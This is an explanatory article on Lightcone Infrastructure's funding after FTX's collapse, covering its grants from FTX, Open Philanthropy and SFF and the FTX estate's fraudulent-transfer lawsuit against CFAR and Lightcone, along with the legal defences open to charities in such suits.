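# Lightcone Infrastructure's funding crisis after FTX and the loss of Open Philanthropy support

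## What Lightcone Infrastructure is and who paid for it before 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs the discussion website LessWrong, a smaller site for researchers called the AI Alignment Forum, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in the former Rose Garden Inn. Until late 2022, Lightcone got most of its funding from the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with the crypto exchange that financed it, and the exchange's bankruptcy estate later sued to recover its money. By late 2024 Lightcone had also lost Open Philanthropy's support, because Good Ventures, the foundation that pays most of Open Philanthropy's grants, no longer accepted recommendations to fund Lightcone. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024,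 Oliver Habryka, who has led the organization since 2017, wrote that as a result spending had fallen from about $8 million a year to about $3 million, and that Lightcone had around $200,000 in the bank.

Most of the people who use and support Lightcone's projects belong to the rationalist community, a loose network that formed in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays about reasoning and decision-making. Its members try to correct errors in their own thinking, and many believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and a handful of wealthy donors have funded much of both.

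### From a website to a campus

LessWrong is older than Lightcone, and by the mid-2010s the original site had decayed. It still had moderators and running servers, but hardly anyone was developing the software. Habryka thinks that missing the move to mobile phones was a large part of its decline. He and a small team built a new version, which they launched in 2017. By his figures, almost every measure of activity has since grown four- to fivefold, to about twice the old site's peak, with about 30,000 new posts by late 2024. The team also built the AI Alignment Forum so that newcomers could learn the field from written explanations without knowing its few researchers personally. The Effective Altruism Forum, which other people run, has used the same code since 2019.

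In 2021 the team widened its work and took its present name. SFF listed a grant to "LessWrong" in the first half of that year and one to "Lightcone Infrastructure" in the second. The pandemic was easing, and LessWrong users had told the team in interviews that they lacked collaborators and close feedback more than website features. So Lightcone opened shared offices in Berkeley, which it ran through 2022 and into early 2023, and then bought and renovated the hotel that became Lighthaven. In an earlier appeal, from mid-2023, Lightcone also listed among its work the software behind SFF's grant rounds, its own grant programme called Lightspeed Grants, and investigations of harm done by people and institutions in the community.

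### The legal umbrella of CFAR

For most of this period Lightcone was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning skills to adults in workshops. Lightcone had its own management and made its own decisions, but CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, meaning the charity that legally receives and holds money for a project without charitable status. Funders still treated the two as separate causes. In the first half of 2021, the investor Jaan Tallinn gave $1,207,000 to CFAR for its own work and $1,055,000 to LessWrong, and CFAR was the legal recipient of both.

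Lightcone paid CFAR a fee under the arrangement, but the amount is hard to isolate because Lightcone included it in an $800,000 line item for the year to mid-2023, along with legal expenses, part of Habryka's salary and other overhead. The arrangement also involved CFAR in Lightcone's troubles. Habryka consulted CFAR before writing publicly in 2023 about whether Lightcone would pay back FTX money.

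Lightcone left CFAR's fiscal sponsorship soon afterwards. Habryka still called CFAR "our fiscal sponsor" in mid-2023, but Impala's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*, a database entry built on the annual returns that American charities file with the tax authority, shows Lightcone reporting its own programmes for 2024. The change therefore came after mid-2023, probably before the end of that year. In its late 2024 appeal, Lightcone called itself a registered 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities whose donors can deduct their gifts. It has since become a fiscal sponsor itself. In 2025 it was the receiving charity for a $371,000 grant to AI Lab Watch, a separate project, according to Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, which reproduces SFF's list.

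### How the three funders decided

The FTX Foundation opened its grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022 with money from the exchange FTX and its affiliates. A small staff under Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, chose grants from an open call for applications and from its own searches. The fund also gave outside "regrantors" budgets from which they could propose grants. It made grants quickly and wanted its grantees to grow. Habryka says that FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and that he therefore never planned for the campus to break even.

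Staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, investigate and recommend grants, and a donor then decides whether to pay for them. For most grants that donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For example, Open Philanthropy credited Claire Zabel with investigating a $300,000 grant to LessWrong, and Good Ventures listed the same grant in its own entry, *LessWrong* (2020), dated April 2020. For years the donor's decision looked like a formality, and grantees had little reason to think about it.

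The staff relied partly on surveys. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people who it thought were doing valuable work on global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI, what had helped them get there. It weighted each answer by how valuable it expected that person's work to be, then compared each organization's total credit with its budget. Habryka reproduced some of the results in his appeal. LessWrong had cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers service 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a summer programme for gifted students that relies largely on volunteers, did better, at $9.

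These figures are rough, and the comparison was incomplete, since Open Philanthropy chose organizations partly by how easily it could get their budgets. In a comment under the appeal, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on the Lightcone grants added that the survey was poor at detecting harm because it reached people whose careers had gone well by Open Philanthropy's standards. The grantmaker also cautioned that an average is a poor guide to the effect of additional funding. Because users write most of what appears on LessWrong, the grantmaker guessed that returns to extra money fall off three to ten times more steeply there than at many other grantees, but called that number "very made-up". The grantmaker still judged LessWrong's past effect strongly positive.

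SFF makes grants in rounds, appointing a group of recommenders for each one instead of relying on a permanent staff of investigators. In these years there were usually six recommenders, some of them anonymous. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes the method, which SFF calls the S-Process. Each recommender draws up a marginal value function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do once the applicant already has a given sum. For example, a recommender might value the first $300,000 for a website above anything else in the round, but the next $300,000 less than a first grant to a new research group. The recommenders discuss and revise their curves. The funders, chiefly Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value leaving another dollar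 to each person's judgement. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money and proposes a grant for each applicant, and the funders can still change the amounts by hand.

SFF's system deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody likes, which suits an unusual organization with strong admirers, such as Lightcone. Lightcone also wrote the software for the process, and Habryka was a recommender in all three of the 2020 and 2021 rounds that awarded money to LessWrong or Lightcone. Habryka says SFF has strict recusal rules, under which recommenders with ties to an applicant cannot recommend money for it.

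### What they gave, 2020 to 2022

Lightcone filed no tax return of its own for these years because it was legally part of CFAR, so the funders' published lists are the best record of what it received.

Open Philanthropy's support was $300,000 in 2020 and $460,000 in May 2021. Good Ventures' *LessWrong* (2021) describes the second grant as general support for the website and the team's related projects. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $4.5 million over two years. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes this funding as support for the offices as well as the forum.

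The money from SFF's rounds was less regular. LessWrong received $430,000 in the first half of 2020, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) attributes to SFF itself, Tallinn and the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The $1,055,000 from Tallinn followed in early 2021. Later that year Lightcone received another $880,000, including $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists as a donor beside Tallinn. Lightcone received nothing in the first half of 2022. In the second half Tallinn gave it $1 million, the second-largest award in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). Lightcone received $400,000 of that early as a "Speculation Grant", an advance that SFF offers to applicants who do not want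 to wait for the end of a round.

Habryka wrote in his appeal that Lightcone gave up $1.7 million in a settlement, around half of what it had received from the FTX Future Fund. That puts the original grants at roughly $3.4 million.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, paid by Good Ventures | SFF rounds | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $300,000 | $430,000 | – |
| 2021 | $460,000 | $1,935,000 | – |
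| 2022 | $4,500,000 (over two years) | $1,000,000 | about $3.4 million |
| Total | $5,260,000 | $3,365,000 | about $3.4 million |

The SFF figures are recommendations, and SFF warns that a few recommended grants never go through. The table also omits gifts from anyone other than these three funders.

Habryka's appeal described the loss, "extremely roughly", as though each of the three funders had supplied a third of Lightcone's money in 2022. That is close to the split over the three years together, when Open Philanthropy supplied about 44 per cent of the total and the other two about 28 per cent each. For 2022 alone it overstates SFF's share, which was about 15 per cent even counting only half of Open Philanthropy's two-year grants towards that year. On the published numbers, the two funders that Lightcone was about to lose had been paying for considerably more than two thirds of its work.

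### Timeline

- 2022: The FTX Future Fund makes its first grant to Lightcone, with CFAR as the legal recipient.
- September 2022: Open Philanthropy recommends $4.5 million over two years.
- November 2022: The Future Fund's staff resign and FTX files for bankruptcy.
- Mid-2023: Lightcone, by now renovating the Rose Garden Inn, appeals for $3 million to $6 million. Over the year McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, give $1 million each.
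- October 2023: Good Ventures awards a further $2.96 million over two years, the last large grant from this source. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) labels $370,000 of it an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects.
- 2024: Lightcone reports to the tax authority as a charity in its own right.
- By late 2024: Lightcone settles with the FTX estate for $1.7 million, which Tallinn and SFF's parent organization, SFC, advance. Good Ventures has by now ruled out further grants.
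- November 2024: A $1 million interest payment on the Lighthaven loan falls due, and Lightcone negotiates a delay until March 2025.
- Late 2024: Lightcone asks the public for $3 million to get through the next twelve months.
- 2025 to 2026: Lightcone seeks $2 million for another year's operations. In August 2026 its donation page on Every.org, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, had the total at $1,458,355 from 69 supporters.

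## The FTX grants and what remained of them when FTX failed

### The payments

The best list of the FTX payments is in the complaint that the FTX estate filed against CFAR and Lightcone. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, dates the filing to 13 May 2024. The complaint dates the payments to 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October 2022. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Habryka about these dates in 2024, he said the timeline was roughly right and all the money had arrived in 2022, though he had not checked each date.

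The first and largest payment was a $2 million grant that CFAR received in March. The Future Fund had opened its three-week call for applications only on 28 February, so this grant must have come through the staff's own searches or a regrantor. It was large by the fund's standards, as only 41 of the 262 grants and investments the fund had made through all its channels by June 2022 were for $500,000 or more.

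North Dimension, one of the FTX companies that later sued, wired $500,000 on 13 July and another $500,000 on 18 August to the title company handling the sale of the Rose Garden Inn. A title company holds a buyer's deposit until the sale closes. On 3 October the FTX Foundation approved a further $1.5 million for "General Support for Lightcone" and paid it the same day in ten transfers.

*FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), an article on the crypto news site Protos, reports 14 more wires after the March grant, totaling $2.9 million. The ten October transfers and the two deposit wires account for 12 of the 14 and $2.5 million of the total. That leaves two wires, totaling $400,000, for 8 July and 20 September.

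| Date in 2022 | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2,000,000 | CFAR | Grant for Lightcone's work |
| 8 July and 20 September | $400,000 together | CFAR | Probably grants for Lightcone's work |
| 13 July | $500,000 | Title company | Deposit on the Rose Garden Inn |
| 18 August | $500,000 | Title company | Deposit on the Rose Garden Inn |
| 3 October | $1,500,000 | CFAR | General support for Lightcone |
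| Total | $4,900,000 | | |

Most of the disagreement over the total is about whether to count the deposit. The estate and the press include it and put the total at nearly $5 million. Habryka excludes it because he says Lightcone never owned that money, and gives a figure of around $4 million. Without the deposit, the table adds up to $3.9 million. Protos lists the $1 million deposit as a payment on top of the $4.9 million, which would raise the total to $5.9 million, but the number of wires fits only if the $4.9 million already includes the deposit.

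The $3.4 million estimate, based on the size of the settlement, is about half a million dollars too low. The $1.7 million that Lightcone gave up was 44 per cent of $3.9 million, a share that might loosely be described as "around half".

### What the money was for

Habryka says the grants paid mostly for the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. People outside Lightcone also used the offices. Lightcone gave free office space to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

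The only condition on the October grant was that Lightcone spend it on its charitable work, which left the choice of project to Lightcone. Lightcone bought a hotel a month later, and the estate alleged that a material part of the money went into it. Habryka said that FTX never paid directly for Lighthaven. Even if that is true, it settles little, because using FTX money for office rent would free money from other sources to pay the builders.

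According to the complaint, the loan for the purchase included $3.5 million for renovation and repairs. Lightcone Infrastructure later put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million, so over the whole project it had to find roughly $2.5 million elsewhere. Unrestricted gifts, whether from FTX, Open Philanthropy or Tallinn, made that gap easier to cover.

### Lightcone's accounts in November 2022

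Lightcone completed the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Habryka's accounts of Lightcone's position at that point differ slightly. In his first reply on the forum, he wrote that Lightcone had already spent almost all the grant money on the programmes FTX wanted to support. He then told a critic that the money "had been spent or committed in contracts".

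The wording about contracts fits the dates better. When FTX failed, the October grant was 39 days old. Lightcone was spending about $8 million a year before its cuts, and at that rate it would have used some $850,000, a little over half the grant. Excluding the construction of Lighthaven, its spending averaged only around $2.3 million a year from 2020 to early 2023. Unless Lightcone had already run up bills in expectation of the grant, a good part of it was probably still in CFAR's accounts when FTX went bankrupt.

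Habryka's account suggests that much of this money was meant for the builders. He wrote that Lightcone had run out of money completely by early 2023, when it had paid off its liabilities from the renovation, and that it stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year. He pointed his critics to an older comment for a breakdown of the FTX grants but did not list the contracts, so an outsider cannot tell how much Lightcone owed builders in November 2022, how much it owed for offices and salaries, or which contracts it could still have cancelled.

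Some of the money was neither spent nor legally committed when FTX collapsed. Habryka says that Lightcone later offered the estate a large part of its assets and reserves, apparently about $700,000 out of $900,000, which he described as more than this remainder. On his figures, the remainder was therefore less than $700,000, or at most 18 per cent of the grants.

The complaint calls the $1 million deposit a loan that FTX expected back once the hotel financing closed, and says that FTX's records show no repayment. Habryka says that the title company was due to return it at almost the same time that FTX collapsed. The title company tried to reach North Dimension at its usual address, got no answer, and after a few weeks asked Lightcone how to return the money. Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. A commenter found it odd that the money was still there in 2024, since such accounts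 in California usually close within two months. Habryka was also puzzled, and told the news site SFGate that he was only guessing that the title company still held the deposit. Whether or not it did, Lightcone could not have used the money to pay its bills.

CFAR legally held whatever remained. A separate corporation, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., had existed since 13 October 2022, but Habryka wrote in 2024 that the most real thing it had done was take a $50 deposit from him, and he still described Lightcone as a project of CFAR. Lightcone therefore left CFAR's sponsorship only after the lawsuit began in May 2024, later than its tax filings alone suggest.

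### The request for money to repay creditors

Habryka says that in 2023 he asked Lightcone's two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to give anything for a settlement or repayment. SFF did not say whether Lightcone could use its grant that way, and the grant barely covered the debts Lightcone already had.

The published grants are consistent with this. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants were intended for LessWrong, exploratory work on new projects and, through the exit grant, Lightcone's other work. None of the money was for creditors. But the published purposes don't show whether Habryka asked for something else and was refused, so that part relies on his account.

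Lightcone may not have needed new money to pay FTX's creditors. Part of the $4.5 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended two months before the collapse was meant for work after FTX failed, and in 2023 Lightcone also received $1 million gifts from Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin. It could have closed projects sooner and put some of this money towards creditors. However, Open Philanthropy had refused to fund such payments, and McCaleb and Buterin had not chosen to support them. Lightcone also credits their two gifts with helping it survive the year.

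Lightcone may also have had property to offer creditors. By late 2024 it owned a debt-free building next to Lighthaven, worth about $1 million, but was struggling to borrow against it because banks were unsure how to treat its legal form. If Lightcone already owned the building in 2023, it would have struggled to turn it into cash quickly.

These facts support the claim that Lightcone had little uncommitted money and that the donors it asked did not give it more for this purpose, but they do not show that nothing was left. CFAR's finances are a separate question. When a commenter asked Habryka whether CFAR, the legal recipient of the grants, had made an offer of its own, he replied that answering might breach legal privilege.

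### Whether grantees ought to return the money

The commenter who raised the dates also questioned the morality of keeping money that FTX might have obtained by fraud. Habryka had written several times about the harm that effective altruism may have done through FTX, and had wished that someone had prevented it, so the commenter found it strange that he had not taken the chance to give the money back. The commenter contrasted Lightcone with Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for effective altruist projects, which paid the estate as much as it had received in 2022.

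Habryka said he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to. His request to the funders supports this, since he had no need to make it if he only wanted to keep what he had. But he admits that in 2023 he left some of the estate's messages unanswered on the advice of lawyers, which he now thinks was "kind of a mistake". Someone eager to repay would more likely have started talks with the estate, even with nothing to offer yet.

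Comparing Lightcone with Effective Ventures may tell us little about which charity took the moral question more seriously. When Effective Ventures' American arm agreed to pay $22.5 million, Habryka guessed in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was covering the bill. If he was right, Open Philanthropy paid for Effective Ventures' restitution but refused to pay for Lightcone's, so Effective Ventures was luckier in its donors.

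Other grantees disagreed about how much they were obliged to return. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return its whole grant of $1.25 million. It believed that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of its legal status, and set it aside until it could see how to return it responsibly. ARC said it might reconsider if the customers unexpectedly got all their money back. It called the decision "particularly straightforward" in its own case because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to replace it, neither of which was true of Lightcone.

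Eliezer Yudkowsky took a narrower view the day after the bankruptcy, writing that grantees who had done the work FTX funded should not feel morally bound to return the money. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite*, by a blogger with two FTX grants totalling $33,000, took a similar position. It argued that money already spent on salaries, taxes or moving costs was gone, and that only unspent money should go to the victims, at least where the grantee could give it up without great hardship.

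According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. These repayments are poor evidence of what the non-profits thought they owed, because they also had reason to fear a lawsuit.

The argument for returning only unspent money is that a grantee who has paid its staff and landlord has nothing left to hand over, so any repayment must come out of other donors' gifts or future work. A commenter who argued the legal points at length with Habryka gave the best reply, which was that the charity had at least got some value for its cause out of the donation, while FTX's victims got nothing. The same commenter doubted that Lightcone's ability to pay had much bearing on whether its offer was fair. Habryka accepted that the legal duty did not depend on still having the money, but he thought bankruptcy law was "kind of broken"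 for nonprofits and noted that some judges who had felt bound to rule against nonprofits had called for reform.

The rule about unspent money is hard to apply to Lightcone because the result depends on whether money promised to builders counts as spent. If it does, Lightcone owed less than $700,000 on Habryka's figures, and his rejected offer would have more than covered it. But FTX's customers had not agreed to pay for a hotel renovation, and Lightcone would still own the improved building afterwards. Someone who gives these facts a lot of weight could treat much of the October grant as unspent and put the debt well above $700,000. On ARC's view, the whole $3.9 million belonged to the customers, and Lightcone's lack of cash could only delay repayment.

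## The FTX estate's claim and the lawsuit

Under American bankruptcy law, a charity may have to return a gift even if it accepted the money in good faith and spent it as the donor wished. On 13 May 2024 the FTX estate sued CFAR and Lightcone on this basis for about $4.9 million. Habryka's main point, that almost all the money was gone, was a weak legal defence.

### How an estate recovers a gift

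When a company files for bankruptcy, its estate collects what the company owned and shares it among the creditors. Any money the company gave away in its last months leaves less for them, so the US Bankruptcy Code allows the estate to cancel, or "avoid", certain earlier payments and demand the money from the recipients.

Section 548 of the code allows an estate to cancel a payment that the company made in the two years before the bankruptcy petition "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor, as quoted in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 548*. Lawyers call this an actual fraudulent transfer. Only the payer's intent matters, so a recipient who knew nothing of the fraud can still lose the money. Managers rarely admit to this intent, so courts usually infer it from the circumstances, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order* explains in a case about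 more than $30 million that FTX paid the marketer Neil Patel and his companies. A jury had convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in November 2023, but the estate still had to connect his fraud to the particular payments it wanted back.

Section 548 also covers constructive fraudulent transfers, which require no intent to harm. The estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money, and that the company either was insolvent at the time or was left by the payment with too little capital or with debts it could not pay. A gift fails the test of value almost by definition, so only the company's finances are left to dispute. A charity could have argued that FTX was still solvent in March 2022, before that spring's crash in crypto prices. But it would have needed accountants to reconstruct the group's books from very poor records, and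 the estate could have replied that FTX's insiders had been spending customers' deposits all along.

Lightcone could not argue that its grants were too old. Even the earliest came only about eight months before the petition.

Section 544 lets the estate stand in for an ordinary creditor and use state law instead. Delaware's fraudulent transfer statute is nearly identical to section 548 but generally reaches back four years. Germain points out in the textbook chapter *Enhancing the Estate* that state law can therefore reach payments too old for the federal rule. This mattered to Effective Ventures' American arm, which had received donations in 2018 and 2019 and got the estate to drop its claims to them when it settled. For Lightcone, section 544 gave the estate a second legal basis for claiming the same money.

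Under section 550, the estate can recover a cancelled payment, or its value, from the initial recipient, from anyone for whose benefit the company made the payment, and from any later recipient. A later recipient can keep the money if they gave something of value in return, acted in good faith and did not know that the payment could be cancelled. For example, a carpenter whom Lightcone paid out of an FTX grant for a month's work would be able to keep the money, because the carpenter had supplied the labour. CFAR received the grant directly, so it could still owe the full amount even after Lightcone had paid the carpenter. The estate can collect only once for each payment.

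### The defences open to a charity

Lightcone had settled by the end of 2024, more than a year before the closest published ruling on a charity's defences. That ruling came in the estate's suit against Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, which the estate filed on 8 November 2024, three days before its two-year deadline for such suits. Goodly had received $500,000 from FTX's foundation five days after Lightcone's first grant, and $185,000 two weeks after Lightcone's last. In February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware ruled on Goodly's request to dismiss the case in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. She had to assume that the estate's factual allegations were true, so the ruling shows which defences can end a case early, not which would win at trial. Judge John Dorsey, who had Lightcone's case,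 might have ruled differently on some points.

A recipient who took the money in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave the bankrupt company something of value in return. Lightcone probably had a good case on good faith, since nobody has shown that it knew about the fraud when it accepted the grants. It had a weaker case on value, because the money benefited LessWrong's readers and the researchers in Lightcone's offices but gave FTX's companies nothing they could have used to pay their creditors.

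Some grantees argued that Alameda Research, the trading firm that supplied much of the foundation's money, had wanted this work done in 2022 and had therefore received what it paid for, even if its new managers had other priorities. But this argument would protect nearly every gift, since donors usually want what they are paying for. The rule exists to protect creditors, who gain nothing from a donor's satisfaction.

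A charity might also say that its donor gained a better reputation. In the Goodly case, the estate used this against the charity, alleging that the donations had made Bankman-Fried and his colleagues look generous while they were stealing from customers. Owens found it easy to see how a good public image could have hidden the fraud and encouraged outsiders to keep investing, and she accepted this as enough to allege an intent to defraud. She acknowledged that charitable gifts could serve a legitimate business purpose, but found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the gifts to Goodly had.

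Lightcone could have replied that few people had heard of it, so a grant to it did little for Bankman-Fried's image. In October 2024, in a dispute about FTX's purchase of another company, the same court had required the estate to explain exactly how a payment had furthered the fraud. However, Owens considered the combined effect of all the donations, and under that approach it would matter little how obscure any one grantee was.

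The U.S. *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* protects some charitable gifts from clawbacks, but only if the contribution "is made by a natural person", meaning a human being and not a company. The copy of section 548 published by the American Bankruptcy Institute has the same condition. Short summaries can make the protection look wider than it is. For example, Bankruptcy Practice's *Immunity for Charitable Gifts* (2007) describes the Act as stopping trustees from challenging a good-faith charitable contribution as a fraudulent transfer. FTX's grants came from companies and a foundation, so the Act did not cover them.

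The Act protects even an individual's gift only if it is no more than 15 per cent of the donor's gross income for the year or fits the donor's established pattern of giving. The Act also applies only to constructive fraud, so an estate that can prove an intent to defraud can still recover the gift.

Habryka thought that Congress could have improved the law substantially by counting foundations and corporations as natural persons here. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who knew this part of the law well thought the change would do little for an organization in Lightcone's position, because FTX's donor was a fraudster and the exception for intent would still apply. The commenter also doubted that anyone could set a sensible limit for companies, because their profit margins vary so much. For example, a grocery chain with $1 billion in sales and $20 million in profit could give away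 $150 million under a 15 per cent rule, over seven times its profit, and leave its suppliers unpaid.

The same commenter considered other reforms. One state had shortened its look-back period after a fraud hurt many of its charities, but Lightcone had received all of its money within about seven months, so only an extremely short period would have helped. Such a period would also tempt the owners of a failing business to give its money to causes they liked before creditors could get it. A limit based on profits would not have covered FTX, which claimed large losses on its taxes, nor would an exception for donors with a long record of giving. The commenter was more open to protecting large corporate gifts if the donor had a proper audit. Such a rule might have helped in 2022 by giving charities a reason to ask for FTX's accounts before taking the money.

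Section 548 covers only the bankrupt company's own property, and FTX's foundation did not file for bankruptcy with the companies. Goodly therefore argued that its money had come from the foundation and that the estate had no claim to it. This is probably the best legal argument a grantee of the foundation had. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware had already held that payments by a company outside the bankruptcy do not create this kind of liability.

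If the foundation was truly separate, a grantee could also argue that it was a later recipient, and then giving the foundation some value would be enough. CFAR could have pointed to its promise to spend the October grant on Lightcone's charitable work, but a court might not have accepted that promise as value.

The estate replied that the foundation and the companies were really one enterprise. It alleged that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues controlled both, that most of the foundation's money was Alameda money mixed with customers' deposits, and that the money for each grant had passed from the companies through the foundation to Goodly within a single day. Owens found these allegations sufficient for the case to go ahead. She said the earlier cases were different because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that the bankrupt company's own assets had moved.

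North Dimension, which wired the two deposit payments in Lightcone's case, was itself one of the bankrupt companies, so the estate's claim to those payments did not depend on this argument.

Courts excuse a mere conduit, such as a bank that receives a transfer for a customer. CFAR might have argued that it too was an intermediary because it received the grants on behalf of Lightcone, but as fiscal sponsor it legally owned the grants and was responsible for how Lightcone spent them. There was also no separate organization to which it could have passed on the liability.

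By the time of the suit, the estate expected to repay most customers the dollar value their accounts had on the day of the bankruptcy. Section 550 allows an estate to recover money only for its own benefit, and some courts have held that it cannot collect more than it needs to pay its creditors. Patel made this argument, but the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware called it premature because payments to creditors had only begun, the projections could change, and some creditors expected far less than full payment. Lightcone would have received the same answer in 2024, when the court had not yet approved, or had only just approved, the plan for repaying creditors. The expected payments do weaken the moral case for returning a grant, since the money would be less likely to go to a customer who would otherwise have lost savings.

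### The complaint and Lightcone's answers

FTX Trading, Alameda, North Dimension and two companies behind FTX's American exchange sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC (which owned the hotel) and the FTX Foundation, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the docket. They presumably included FTX's own foundation because it had paid some of the grants, and the court would have to decide whose money it was.

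The docket lists the suit under fraudulent transfers and under the recovery of money or property on other grounds. The estate's complaint against Goodly, filed six months later, is a useful guide to how its lawyers built these cases. It had six counts: actual and constructive fraud under section 548, the same two claims under Delaware law, recovery of the money under section 550, and unjust enrichment. Owens dismissed only the unjust enrichment count, so Goodly still had to face the other five. Unjust enrichment requires that the recipient had no justification for keeping the money, which usually means some wrongdoing or mistake, and the estate had alleged neither against Goodly. She gave the estate thirty days to ask to amend that count.

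The table sets the estate's main allegations against CFAR and Lightcone beside Habryka's public answers.

| The estate's allegation | Habryka's answer |
|---|---|
| The defendants received about $4.9 million in fraudulent transfers. | Lightcone received about $4 million in grants and never owned the deposit. |
| The $1 million deposit was a loan, and FTX's records show no repayment. | The title company held the deposit and tried to return it to FTX. |
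| A material part of the October grant went into Lightcone and the purchase and renovation of the hotel. | The grants paid mostly for the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and no FTX money went into the purchase. |
| CFAR ignored the estate's approaches for months in 2023. | He left some of them unanswered because lawyers told him to wait. |

Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. had the simplest defence of the four. Habryka incorporated it ten days after FTX's last payment, so it could not have been the initial recipient of a grant, and according to him it had not received any of the money later.

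The estate had a practical reason to link the grants to the hotel. Lightcone had little cash, but Lightcone Rose Garden LLC owned a property that had cost $16.5 million. If the estate could show that grant money had gone into the building, it could pursue the LLC as a later recipient. The LLC would have struggled to prove that it had given CFAR anything of value in return, since both entities served the same project.

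The estate's lawyers made the allegation about the hotel "upon information and belief", meaning that the estate suspected it but could not yet prove it. Courts accept this at the start of a case because the plaintiff has not seen the other side's records. The estate's own figures also weaken part of the allegation. The estate alleged that Lightcone had borrowed $20 million from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn, to cover the whole purchase price and some of the repairs. Lightcone therefore did not need a grant to pay the seller, though a grant could still have gone toward the renovation, which the loan did not fully cover.

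The loan also limited what the estate could get from the building. The unsigned forum question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* cites a county record of an "assignment of rents", which usually gives a lender the right to a property's income if the borrower defaults. If the loan was secured on the hotel in the usual way, Slimrock would be paid first in any sale, and the estate would get money only if the campus was worth well over $20 million. Slimrock also appeared on a list of FTX's creditors, according to the question, but that may mean little because such lists often include anyone a bankrupt company might owe.

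The deposit raised a different legal problem. If it was a loan, as the estate alleged, FTX had received a promise of repayment in exchange, and the natural claim would be for an unpaid debt rather than the return of a gift. Habryka's answer that Lightcone never held the money is not a complete defense, because section 550 also reaches anyone for whose benefit a payment was made, and the deposit let Lightcone secure the hotel without putting up $1 million of its own. But if the title company still had the money, the estate could collect it there and was not entitled to be paid twice. A few bank statements and a phone call could probably have settled the dispute, and it is strange that it became a lawsuit.

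Habryka conceded the most on the unanswered letters. According to Protos, the estate alleged that CFAR replied only after the estate filed a motion in October 2023 to obtain information from it. Habryka said he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers before choosing one, because so much was at stake. He asked each of them about the letters, and as far as he remembered, they all told him to wait. They doubted the estate was ready to settle such claims and warned that it would use anything he told it against him. He wrote that following a lawyer's advice was generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel very guilty in this case.

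CFAR's silence can't have helped, though it did not make CFAR liable, since the claim depended on the payments. The estate settled with many other nonprofits without suing them, and if CFAR had replied, it would at least have learned what the estate wanted before a court filing made the dispute public.

The defendants obtained more time to respond in June 2024. *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (Lever, 2024), published by the legal news service Law360, reported that a Berkeley nonprofit asked the court on 16 July to dismiss a $5 million FTX suit as "fatally flawed". Given the place, date and amount, the nonprofit was almost certainly CFAR or Lightcone. Goodly's later experience suggests that the request would probably have failed, at least on the main claims. Goodly lost its own request on those claims almost sixteen months into its case, with the exchange of evidence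 and a possible trial still ahead. Lightcone was so short of money that it might not have been able to afford even a defence with a fair chance at trial.

### The Guardian's report and the replies

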